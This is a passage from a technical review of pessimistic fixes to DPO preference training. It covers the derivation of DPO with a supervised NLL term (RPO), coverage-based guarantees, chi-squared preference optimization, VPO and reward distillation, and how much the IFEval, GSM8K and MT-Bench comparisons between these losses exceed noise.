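Here $y_1$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, and $y_0$ is one from a fixed baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of reward functions considered, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss of $r$ on the preference pairs.

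For any given policy, the inner minimum finds a reward function that makes the policy's lead over the baseline small without fitting the data too badly. The weight $\eta$ sets how much a smaller lead counts relative to a worse fit. When $\eta$ is small, the fit matters more, so the reward function stays close to the best fit. A larger $\eta$ allows a reward function that fits less well but reduces the lead further. If no pair bears on a response, lowering its reward doesn't worsen the fit, so a policy gets no credit for writing it. The outer maximum then selects the policy that does best under its own worst-case reward function.

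The baseline is needed because preference pairs provide information only about differences between rewards. Without it, the inner minimum could lower the rewards of even a well-covered policy as far as the class allows, without worsening the fit to the preference data. Comparing the policy with a baseline cancels any such shift. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts a baseline for the same reason, since the uncertainty in its data is about the preference between two options, not the reward of one.

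The comparison also keeps the policy that attains the outer maximum from doing much worse than the baseline, because a policy identical to the baseline has a lead of exactly zero under every reward function. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* reports that this approach is called relative pessimism in offline learning more generally.

The KL term contains no reward, so it doesn't affect which reward function is worst for a policy. But for a given reward function, it makes the best policy unique and gives that policy the closed form used to derive DPO. Liu and colleagues leave the KL term out of their measure of success, which is the expected true reward.

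### From the maximin objective to a training loss

Solving the objective directly would mean finding a separate worst-case reward function for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues avoid this by swapping the order, so that the minimum over reward functions comes first and the maximum over policies second. The policy now only has to maximize its expected reward minus the KL penalty for one given reward function. The solution, $\pi_r$, is the closed-form policy from the first section. It achieves a value of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ is its normalizing constant. Inserting this value leaves a problem in the reward function alone:

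$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-r(x,y_0) + \beta\log Z_r(x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

The last step writes the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as in DPO. The reward of a response is then $\beta$ times its log-ratio, with $\pi_r$ in place of the trained model, plus $\beta\log Z_r(x)$.

In the bracket, the two terms with $Z_r(x)$ cancel, which leaves $-\beta$ times the log-ratio of the baseline response. The reference model's part of that log-ratio doesn't change during training, so it can be dropped. The same substitution turns $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ into the DPO loss. With the language model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, the result is regularized preference optimization (RPO):

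$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big]$$

This is DPO plus an NLL term on baseline responses, with $\alpha = \eta\beta$. Without the subtracted baseline, the intractable $\log Z_r(x)$ would remain in the loss.

The pessimism is easier to see one step earlier, before the substitution. The quantity $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ is a soft maximum of the reward over all responses, so the bracket is small when baseline responses score nearly as well as anything else. Its derivative with respect to the reward of a response $y$ is

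$$\pi_r(y\mid x) - \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

Minimizing the bracket therefore lowers the reward of any response that the policy writes more often than the baseline does. If the policy writes some unlabelled response 30% of the time and the baseline never does, the downward push on its reward is $0.3\eta$, and no preference pair directly counteracts it. In terms of probabilities, this is what imitation does, since raising the likelihood of baseline responses takes probability away from all others. In the three-response example from the first section, the supervised term lowers the reward of c, which no pair supports, so the only minimum is a policy that always writes a.

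The swap also changes training, which now chooses the unfavourable reward function by minimizing the final loss. The language model is the best policy for that reward function, and the same parameters represent both the function and the policy.

Choosing a favorable reward function instead would reverse the sign, making the loss the DPO loss minus a supervised term. Huang and colleagues note that an optimistic method for online learning has this form. Subtracting the term encourages exploration by lowering the likelihood of known responses, so it is natural to read adding it as caution.

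### Why chosen responses can be the baseline

The theory allows different baselines. Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's own responses as one option, and they require at least that the preference data cover the baseline. In their experiments, they use the chosen responses, which meet this requirement because they come from the data. DPO also already computes their log-probabilities. Using the initial model's responses would require extra sampling unless the dataset already contained them.

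The side effect described above is another reason to use chosen responses as the baseline. If the learned policy can't do much worse than the baseline, a better baseline sets a higher floor, and chosen responses should on average be better than rejected ones.

The loss that developers use differs from the one in this argument. The theoretical term averages over everything the baseline policy might write, and on its own it is smallest when the model reproduces the baseline's whole distribution. But a preference dataset usually has one chosen response per prompt, so a flexible enough model can minimize the NLL by memorizing that response, even if the baseline policy would have written thousands of others equally often.

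### The guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy and $N$ the number of preference pairs. The theorem sets $\beta = 1/\sqrt{N}$ and gives a formula for $\eta$. For a target policy $\pi$ that the data cover, it then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\sqrt{L} + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

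True rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $C$ is the coverage coefficient, explained below. $L$ is the logarithm of the number of essentially different reward functions in the class, divided by $\delta$. The KL divergence is an average over prompts.

The shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as much data. The target can be any policy that the data cover, including one much better than the reference model, though the KL term is larger for a target far from the reference model.

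The proof compares two effects of error in a reward function. Let $\Delta$ be the root mean square error in the reward differences on the data pairs. This error can reduce the target's apparent lead over the baseline by at most $C\Delta$. It also makes the reward function fit the data worse than the true reward does, which adds a penalty of at least $2\kappa^2\Delta^2/\eta$, apart from sampling noise, where $\kappa = 1/(1+e^R)^2$. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error and the reduction grows only in proportion to it, the reduction can exceed the penalty by at most $C^2\eta/(8\kappa^2)$.

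A small $\eta$ keeps this damage low, but the noise in a finite number of comparisons contributes $3L/(\eta N)$, which grows as $\eta$ shrinks. The theorem's $\eta$ balances the two as well as possible when $C$ is unknown. If $C$ were known, a better choice of $\eta$ would make the bound grow with $C$ instead of $C^2$.

The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ reflects how little we learn from a comparison when one response is already clearly better. If two responses have equal rewards, raising one response's reward by 1 changes its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If that response is already ahead by 4, the same increase changes its chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which takes many more comparisons to detect.

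This factor is 13.8 at $R = 1$ and about 22,300 at $R = 5$. With 60,000 pairs, $C = 1$ and $L = 12$, and leaving out the KL term, the bound on the shortfall is 0.24 at $R = 1$. At $R = 5$ it is 387, which is useless because no policy can fall short by more than 5.

The proof is looser here than necessary. It uses $1/(1+e^R)^2$ as a lower limit on the slope of the sigmoid, but the smallest slope on this range is $e^R$ times larger. Using that slope, with $\eta$ adjusted to match, would reduce the two factors to 5.1 and 150, and the bound at $R = 5$ to 2.6. That bound is still weak, but it rules something out.

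### What the data have to cover

The coverage coefficient measures how wrong a reward function can be about the target policy while being nearly right about the data. For a reward function $r$, let $d_r(y_1, y_0)$ be the true difference in reward between two responses minus the difference according to $r$. Then

$$C = \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi,\ y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[d_r(y_1,y_0)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[d_r(y_1,y_0)^2\big]}}$$

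or zero if this is negative. If a reward function that is off by 0.1 on the data can underrate the target's lead by at most 0.3, $C$ is 3. If some reward function is exactly right on every pair the data could contain but still underrates the target, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for that target. When the target is the baseline itself, $C$ is zero, because the errors cancel.

The main benefit of pessimism is that the data need to cover only the target policy. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that plain DPO's guarantee, at least with linear models, depends on how well the data cover every policy in the class. This resembles the condition in the first section, where DPO performed well if the reference model gave every response a reasonable probability.

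Some coverage is unavoidable, though, because no change to the loss can make up for comparisons missing from the data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from which Liu and colleagues take their coefficient, proves lower bounds that show why a coverage condition of this kind is necessary. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound that also depends on coverage and applies to every purely offline preference method, including plain DPO.

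Liu and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the largest ratio of how often the target and baseline would produce a pair of responses to how often that pair appears in the data. The same ratio, which can be enormous for text, also bounds $C^2$. Model B made its chosen response 22,000 times as likely as the reference model did. If the reference model had written the data, a target policy like Model B would allow $C^2$ to be as large as roughly 22,000.

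The actual coefficient can be far smaller if information about one response's reward also helps determine the rewards of others. For example, if rewards depended only on a response's length and politeness, a few thousand comparisons would be enough to determine the reward of every possible response. But such a simple class of reward functions is unlikely to contain the true reward. A richer class is more likely to contain it but tends to raise both $C$ and $L$.

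*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes that a similar coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" and gives this as a reason to collect new preferences during training.

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about their own setup. They argue that if the two responses in a pair are of similar quality, either could have won, so responses like the chosen ones also appear among the rejected ones. It is then enough for the chosen responses to cover the target policy. This is reasonable for two samples from the same model, but less so for data like the Olmo 3 pairs described earlier, which pair a strong model's response with a very weak one's. Such data almost never compare two good responses directly. The reward class could still link good responses through their comparisons with weak ones, but only if it generalizes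 well.

### Where language models strain the premises

The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class, that every reward in the class lies between 0 and $R$, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The bound on rewards limits every margin to at most $R$, but the practical loss does not enforce this limit.

In the setting of Fisch and colleagues' proof from the first section, the DPO loss reaches its minimum only when the margins are infinite. Adding the NLL term doesn't make them finite, because a model that always writes the chosen response also has an infinite margin. Early stopping keeps the margins finite in real runs, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

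Swapping the minimum and maximum requires a further condition. Suppose the data contain no information about two replies, p and q, and the class contains only two reward functions. One gives p a reward of 1 and q a reward of 0, the other does the reverse, and both give the baseline reply 0. With the KL term left out for now, a policy that produces p and q equally often beats the baseline by 0.5 on average under either function, which is the best possible worst case. After the swap, the reward function is chosen first, and the best policy for it always produces the reply with reward 1. Under the other function, that policy only matches the baseline, so the swapped problem selects a policy whose worst-case lead is 0 instead of 0.5.

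The trouble disappears if the class also contains the average of the two functions, which gives both replies 0.5. The swapped problem then selects this function, since no policy can lead by more than 0.5 under it. Every mixture of p and q does equally well under the average, so the KL term determines which one is chosen. If the reference model gives p and q equal probability, the result is the even mixture, which also solves the original problem.

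Liu and colleagues assume a property of this kind, along with compactness, which ensures that a minimum exists. The property holds if the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. They give linear reward models and the class of all Lipschitz functions (those with bounded slope) as examples.

A neural network of fixed size doesn't generally have this property. For implicit rewards, averaging two reward functions corresponds to taking the geometric mean of two policies' probabilities for each complete response and rescaling the results to sum to one. A language model generates one token at a time, and there is no reason to expect some setting of its parameters to reproduce that distribution exactly. Huang and colleagues call the convexity condition unrealistic for language models and find it surprising that the optimistic online counterpart doesn't need such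 a condition. This is probably because an optimistic objective maximizes over both the reward and the policy, and two maximizations can always be done in either order.

Convexity is a sufficient condition, so a network that lacks it might still give nearly the right answer after the swap, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

The theorem also describes an exact solution, the minimum of the loss. Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral model for one epoch and their Gemma model for two, with a supervised term that began at about 1% of the DPO part. The loss contours of Cho and colleagues suggested that a small weight can move the minimum a long way while barely changing the path of a short run. Any benefit in such a run has to come from the path, which the theorem does not describe.

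The guarantee also extends to new prompts, but the bound grows with the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in the new distribution and its frequency in training. To check whether this ratio is bounded for the chat benchmarks, Liu and colleagues represented each prompt as a vector of 1,536 numbers, reduced the vectors to their two main directions and plotted them. They took the plots as evidence that the condition approximately holds. This evidence is weak, because prompts can overlap in two directions and still be far apart in the other 1,534.

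### How much weight the theorem prescribes

The formula for the weight is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{(1+e^R)^2}\sqrt{\frac{24\,L}{N}}$$

(The end of the proof leaves out the first factor, but the stated bound requires it.) UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000 prompts, so with one pair per prompt, $\sqrt{24/N}$ is 0.02. The rest depends on the reward range $R$ and the complexity $L$ of the reward class.

| Prescribed eta for 60,000 pairs | L = 1 | L = 12 | L = 7 billion |
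|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 | 121 |
| R = 5 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000031 | 0.075 |

An $L$ of 12 corresponds to about 8,000 distinguishable reward functions when $\delta$ is 0.05. An $L$ of 7 billion is a crude estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters, counting one unit per parameter. The prescribed weights in the table differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

The 0.005 that Liu and colleagues selected by validation loss matches one of the entries, but this doesn't confirm the theory. At $R = 5$, the same value would require an $L$ of about 31 million. $R = 1$ is also hard to believe, because it means people would prefer the best possible response to the worst possible one only 73% of the time, even if the worst were gibberish.

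For the largest class, the weight of 121 would make the supervised term overwhelm the preference comparison, and the bound would be in the thousands even though the reward can't exceed 1. Bounds of this type are often far too loose for neural networks, whose effective complexity may be much lower than their parameter count. But the theorem provides no way to measure that complexity, so developers still have to tune the weight.

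The formula does offer a scaling rule. With four times as many pairs, $\eta$ should be half as large. Since the theorem also sets $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the weight $\alpha = \eta\beta$ should fall to a quarter. This makes sense if the term guards against uncertainty, because more data reduce uncertainty. However, the prescribed $\beta$ for 60,000 pairs is about 0.004, far below the common value of 0.1, so developers who keep $\beta$ fixed are already outside the theorem's settings.

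### What the theorem doesn't say about chosen responses

The guarantee covers the average true reward of the policy's responses, not the probability of the chosen responses. If the policy finds better responses, it may make them more likely by taking some probability from the chosen ones. Even with no gain in quality, the policy could spread its probability over many equally good wordings, making each chosen response less likely without lowering the average reward.

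Liu and colleagues treat a falling likelihood as a sign of overoptimization. They reason that if the implicit reward of a poor response is too high, that response becomes more likely and takes probability from better ones. That is correct, but the probability can also go to a better response, as in Song and colleagues' example.

The loss does limit how far the chosen responses can fall, but the limit is very loose. At the start of training, the DPO part is $\log 2$, and it can't go below zero. If the total loss ends no higher than it began, the NLL part can have grown by at most $\log 2$. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses in the training data is then at least

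$$-\frac{\log 2}{\alpha}$$

With the alphas that Liu and colleagues apparently used, 0.00005 and 0.00025, this limit allows average falls of about 13,900 and 2,770 respectively. The chosen responses in UltraFeedback had an average log-probability of about -360 under the Mistral model that Shen and colleagues measured, so neither value protects them in practice. The smaller falls under RPO are an experimental finding, and neither the theorem nor this limit implies them.

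Pipano and colleagues treat resistance to displacement as a separate property with its own condition. They study versions of DPO that replace the KL divergence with another divergence, defined by a function $f$ of the probability ratio $t$ between the trained and reference models. They find that $f$ must have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more to counter the fall in the probability of chosen responses. The function for the KL divergence, $t\log t$, has its minimum at about 0.37, so it doesn't meet this condition. The condition doesn't involve coverage or the true reward. It is also only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the chosen responses stay likely.

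## Is the supervised term the right kind of pessimism?

The guarantee for DPO with a supervised term requires a convex class of reward functions, which a neural network doesn't generally provide. Huang and colleagues constructed an example in which the term fails without convexity, and proposed another change to DPO that doesn't need it. Their method limits how much more likely a response can become than it was under the reference model. The two forms of caution can conflict, because the supervised term makes chosen responses more likely however rare they were under that model.

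### A tie that the supervised term doesn't break

The simplest version of the example has no prompt and four responses. With $N$ preference pairs, the reference model writes $a_0$ half the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2N)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. The response $a_0$ has a reward of 0.5 and $a_3$ has a reward of 0. Either $a_1$ or $a_2$ has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, and the model can represent only two policies, one for each possibility.

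With 10 pairs, about 12% of datasets contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$, so the comparisons can't show which of them is good. The supervised term doesn't help, because both policies give the same probability to $a_0$ and the same probability to $a_3$. They imitate the data equally well, whether the term uses chosen responses or samples from the reference model.

Suppose $a_1$ is the good response and training ends at the wrong policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, that policy generates the worthless $a_2$ about 94% of the time. The probability of $a_0$ falls from 50% to 6%, although $a_0$ is the better response in every informative pair. The average reward is 0.03, compared with 0.5 for a policy that always generates $a_0$.

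A larger beta makes the policy less greedy but also less able to improve on the reference model. In an extended version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that for every beta, with at least a constant probability, the shortfall is no smaller than a constant divided by $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. Halving an error that shrinks at that rate requires squaring the number of pairs, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. At the usual rate of $1/\sqrt N$, 40,000 pairs would be enough.

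The example refutes a general guarantee, but I wouldn't use it to predict how language models will behave, because the tie depends on having only two policies to choose from. As in the earlier example with two replies, the problem would disappear if the class also contained the average of the two reward functions. The supervised term would then favor a policy that writes $a_0$ 83% of the time and earns 0.50. A large network can represent many such intermediate policies, though perhaps not the ones that would solve the problem.

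### Chi-squared preference optimization

The alternative from Huang and colleagues, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds the probability ratio itself to each log-ratio. With $u$ and $v$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(u + e^{u}) - \beta(v + e^{v})\big)$$

The full version also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to between $-2R$ and $2R$, where true rewards lie between 0 and $R$.

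This loss comes from the same derivation as DPO, with a chi-squared divergence added to the KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1, taken over the reference model's responses, so it penalizes large ratios heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model. Adding the chi-squared divergence lowers that limit to about 9 times.

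In the four-response example, the same wrong reward function does much less damage under χPO. The policy writes $a_0$ 72% of the time and $a_2$ 26% of the time, and earns 0.36. Huang and colleagues cite the increased probability of $a_0$ as evidence that pessimism can mitigate likelihood displacement.

Their guarantee compares the learned policy with any target policy $\pi$. If beta suits the target, the shortfall is at most a constant times

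$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards. As with the supervised term, the data need to cover only the target. The corresponding bound for plain DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* restates, instead uses the largest $C^{\pi}$ of any policy in the class.

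The χPO bound does not require convexity, but it is weaker than Liu and colleagues' bound in how it measures coverage. $C^{\pi}$ treats each response separately, so a target that makes one response 22,000 times as likely counts as badly covered even if the data contain many similar responses. The coefficient in the bound for the supervised term can account for such similarities. Both bounds grow exponentially with the reward range.

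Both theories assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which preferences depend on a hidden score for each response. Huang and colleagues prove that without such scores, data that covers the best policy isn't enough for any offline method. In their construction, only two preference models are possible, but the error stays above a fixed level however many preference pairs there are.

### Does χPO keep the chosen response likely?

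χPO keeps preferred responses likely only near the reference level. The gradient of its loss weights the push on the chosen response by $1 + e^{u}$ and the push on the rejected one by $1 + e^{v}$. Both weights are 2 at the start, so the first step has the same direction as in DPO. In the earlier example with fixed gradients, the chosen log-probability falls by only about 0.07. It starts to rise once the rejected log-probability has fallen by 0.5, because the upward push is then strong enough to outweigh the downward one.

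But when both responses have become much less likely, both weights are close to 1 and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. Without clipping, Model A's chosen response still gets an upward push of only 0.0007. Below the reference level, the upward weight is at most twice the downward weight. If the rejected gradient were three times as long as the chosen one in that example, the chosen response would keep falling, because the upward weight would need to be 2.55 times the downward weight to stop it.

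In the three-response example with a single pair, the degenerate policy that writes c 99% of the time also still minimizes the loss. The guarantee excludes such outcomes through its other conditions. It requires a bound on the implicit rewards of every response and enough pairs sampled from the reference model, and c would soon appear in those pairs.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, with GPT-4o as judge.

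| Beta | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is much more forgiving of a small beta or too many epochs. But the best results of the two methods differ by 0.7 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1, so a developer who already tunes beta and stops in time may gain nothing. The same beta also means a stronger penalty in χPO, which makes the rows with a beta of 0.005 a harsh test for DPO. DPO was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether χPO beats DPO with an NLL term.

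### The same term with a different target

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, arrived at a supervised term by another route. They penalize a reward function in proportion to the value its best policy would achieve, which discourages reward functions that promise too much. Because comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, they require the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Averaged over the pairs, the resulting offline loss is

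$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is Liu and colleagues' loss with the calibration policy in place of their baseline. The loss is DPO plus the NLL term if the chosen responses serve as the calibration policy, but if the reference model does, the added term is a KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one.

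In the three-response example, the minimum under the second choice leaves c at exactly its reference probability of 0.1 for any positive weight and divides the other 0.9 between a and b, with most going to a. Imitating the chosen response would instead reduce the probabilities of both b and c to zero. For long text, though, imitating the reference model gives almost no direct support to a particular chosen response, for much the same reason that an ordinary KL penalty doesn't.

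Cen and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards that are linear in known features. Their theorem sets $\eta = 1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.004 for 60,000 pairs. That is close to the 0.005 that Liu and colleagues selected, but the theorem leaves out constant factors, so the agreement means little.

The bound requires coverage of the optimal policy. It also contains the distance between the average features of the learned policy and those of the calibration policy, weighted most heavily in directions that the data cover poorly. If the data don't cover a direction at all, the worst-case distance grows with the number of pairs and the bound becomes useless. The supervised term should keep the actual distance smaller, but that depends on where training ends. Linear rewards are also convex, so the result doesn't resolve the objection from Huang and colleagues about neural networks.

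### When the chosen response was rare

Suppose the reference model generates a common response g 60% of the time, a poor response l 39.99% of the time and an unusual response w 0.01% of the time. An annotator prefers w to l. The true reward is 0.5 for g and 0 for l. For w, it is 1 if the response is excellent, or 0 if the annotator preferred it by mistake.

The two rows for fitted rewards below assume that a reward model scores w, g and l at 1, 0.5 and 0, with $\beta = 0.1$.

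| Policy | Probability of w | $C^{\pi}$ | Reward if w is excellent | Reward if w is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO plus NLL on w, at its minimum | 100% | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DPO plus a lightly weighted term on reference samples | 40% | 1,600 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Fitted rewards, KL penalty | 2.4% | 7.4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fitted rewards, KL and chi-squared penalty | 0.05% | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
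| Always g | 0% | 1.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The NLL term keeps the chosen response likely but takes the policy as far from the reference model's usual responses as this example allows. The chi-squared penalty keeps the policy closer to those responses. It makes w about five times as likely, but the model still almost never writes it. A policy that always writes g never produces the chosen response, but it is still well covered and better than the reference model.

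Imitating reference samples falls between these extremes. It holds g at 60%, but w can gain nearly all the probability that l loses. A KL divergence in this direction heavily penalizes dropping responses the reference model often writes, but hardly limits how much more likely a rare response becomes.

### Targets from explicit reward models

Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model that DPO removed. For any two responses, they train the language model so that the margin $m$ matches the difference $\Delta$ between the reward model's scores:

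$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = (m - \Delta)^2$$

Like the squared error on rating differences, this regression still lets both log-ratios shift together. But the reward model can score any response, so a developer can add pairs that no annotator has compared. In the three-response example with the true rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, training on the pair of a and b makes a about 148 times as likely as b but doesn't constrain the probability of c. Adding the pair of a and c determines all three probabilities, with a at 99.3%. Fisch and colleagues prove that with sufficiently diverse responses, this regression has the same solution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

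This solution is only as good as the reward model. The pessimistic version therefore uses a family of reward models that likely includes at least one reasonable model, and maximizes the policy's worst-case improvement across that family. Fisch and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a KL term to the regression. Huang and colleagues classify the method as a variant of DPO plus a supervised term on the reference model's responses, so their convexity objection also applies to it.

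Distillation can make the annotator's chosen response less likely if a reward model trained on many comparisons gives that response a low score. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss) on biased data.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* reports that combining ratings with preferences gives better win rates than distillation alone, averaged over three models. It also proves that sufficiently accurate rating differences remove the exponential dependence on the reward range. One of its baselines is called RPO, but this is a method for using ratings, not the loss of Liu and colleagues, so the comparison does not test the supervised term.

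### Reward error or trust in the annotators?

A sceptic could say that the supervised term only replaces trust in a fitted reward with trust in the annotators' picks. The example with w supports this. The term guards against wrongly high rewards for responses outside the data, such as c in the three-response example, but not against a bad chosen response.

Even when annotators are honest, the responses they choose can be only modestly good. Suppose half of a model's responses have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. If each pair contains two random responses, about 62% of the chosen ones have a reward of 1. A policy that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would therefore produce reward-1 responses about 62% of the time, while a policy that learned the underlying preference could approach 100%.

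One reply is that, in Liu and colleagues' theory, the baseline only sets a floor and the prescribed weight on the supervised term shrinks as data accumulate, so the comparisons gradually come to dominate. This reply doesn't cover a developer who fixes a large alpha and trains for many epochs.

There is also a case for trusting the chosen responses over the reference model. The theory of χPO assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, but many preference datasets contain responses from other, often stronger models, which the reference model would rarely write. The chi-squared penalty treats these responses as poorly covered even though annotators judged them directly, while the NLL term raises the probability of the chosen ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses before preference training narrows the gap between the reference model and the dataset.

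The best evidence that the term does more than imitate good answers comes from a small simulation. Cen and colleagues used a problem with 10 responses and random rewards, and calibrated their method to a reference policy generated independently of those rewards, so imitating that policy couldn't teach the learner which responses were good. Over 50 runs, their method still had a consistently smaller shortfall than a learner that used its fitted rewards without adjustment. Some of this may be ordinary shrinkage, since pulling noisy estimates toward any moderate value often helps when data are scarce.

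Their language-model test doesn't separate the two explanations. They trained three models on ARC science questions, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one. Their method was more accurate than DPO and IPO, and it held its accuracy while DPO's dropped significantly after 1,000 steps. But the chosen answers were all correct, so the obvious missing comparison is plain supervised training on them.

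The theory also predicts that subtracting the term helps online learning by encouraging exploration. Cen and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model over three rounds of new preferences. The final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 22.15%, compared with 22.19% for iterative DPO, and the MT-Bench score was 7.61, compared with 7.46. Differences this small give the prediction little support, although three rounds may be too few for exploration to help.

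## Which of these fixes performs best in direct comparisons?

No fix reliably outperforms the others. Cho and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues each compared several losses under one training setup, and each found that their own method did best. The ranking of the two older fixes, DPOP and DPO with an NLL term, changes from test to test, and most gaps between them are small enough to be noise.

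### Bounded-DPO against the older fixes

Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the chosen responses, then trained them on preference pairs. The pairs came from UltraFeedback for the IFEval tests and from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, for GSM8K. The table gives percentages except for MT-Bench.

| Test | DPO | DPO with NLL | DPOP | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
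| IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| IFEval, Llama 3.2 1B | 56.61 | 55.86 | 56.42 | 57.79 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 3.45 | 3.11 | 3.23 | 4.04 |

The IFEval figure averages four accuracies: the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction and the share of individual instructions it followed, each under strict and lenient grading.

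Bounded-DPO comes first in every row. Second place goes to DPOP twice, to plain DPO twice and to the NLL version once.

Cho and colleagues report IFEval scores for more losses on the smallest model. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 23.03, ORPO 25.81 and MinorDPO 26.05. That puts MinorDPO slightly behind DPOP, although Xie and colleagues, who proposed MinorDPO, got their best math scores with it. SPPO (self-play preference optimization) scored 26.57, second to Bounded-DPO. The TRL library's version of SPPO for labelled pairs pulls the two implicit rewards toward +1/2 and -1/2, as Cal-DPO does. If Cho and colleagues used that version, their table includes one test of fixed targets, with a fairly good result.

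In the stress test described earlier, Bounded-DPO had the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, followed by DPOP, the NLL version and DPO. The small Qwen model's IFEval scores, from highest to lowest, rank the methods in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the divergences were not measured on the models in the table, and the order doesn't hold for the 7-billion-parameter model, where DPOP scored lowest.

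### Which gaps are larger than the noise

IFEval has 541 prompts, so the standard error of a single prompt-level accuracy is about 1.8 points for the small Qwen model and 2.0 for the large one. Some of this error cancels when two models answer the same prompts, and the standard error of the difference in their accuracy depends on how often one model succeeds where the other fails. If that happens on 15% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points.

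On the small model, Bounded-DPO scores 1.9 points higher than DPO, a little over one standard error. Under strict grading, the model answers 115 prompts correctly with Bounded-DPO and 101 with DPO. Bounded-DPO's leads over DPOP and the NLL version are smaller. On the other two models, all four losses are within 2 points of each other. None of these differences would be statistically significant by a conventional test. Bounded-DPO's 4.1-point lead over supervised fine-tuning probably would be, so there is much stronger evidence that preference training helped than that any one loss helped most.

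On GSM8K, Bounded-DPO leads DPO by 2.5 points and the NLL version by 3.0, and each score has a standard error of a little over 1.2 points. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the gaps are 1.4 and 1.7 standard errors of the difference. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the problems, the gaps are 2.0 and 2.5 standard errors. Bounded-DPO scored between 29.4 and 29.9 with all five mixing weights that Cho and colleagues tried, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain its lead. DPO was run only once, so an unlucky run could still explain its lower score. DPOP is less than a point behind Bounded-DPO and could easily be as good.

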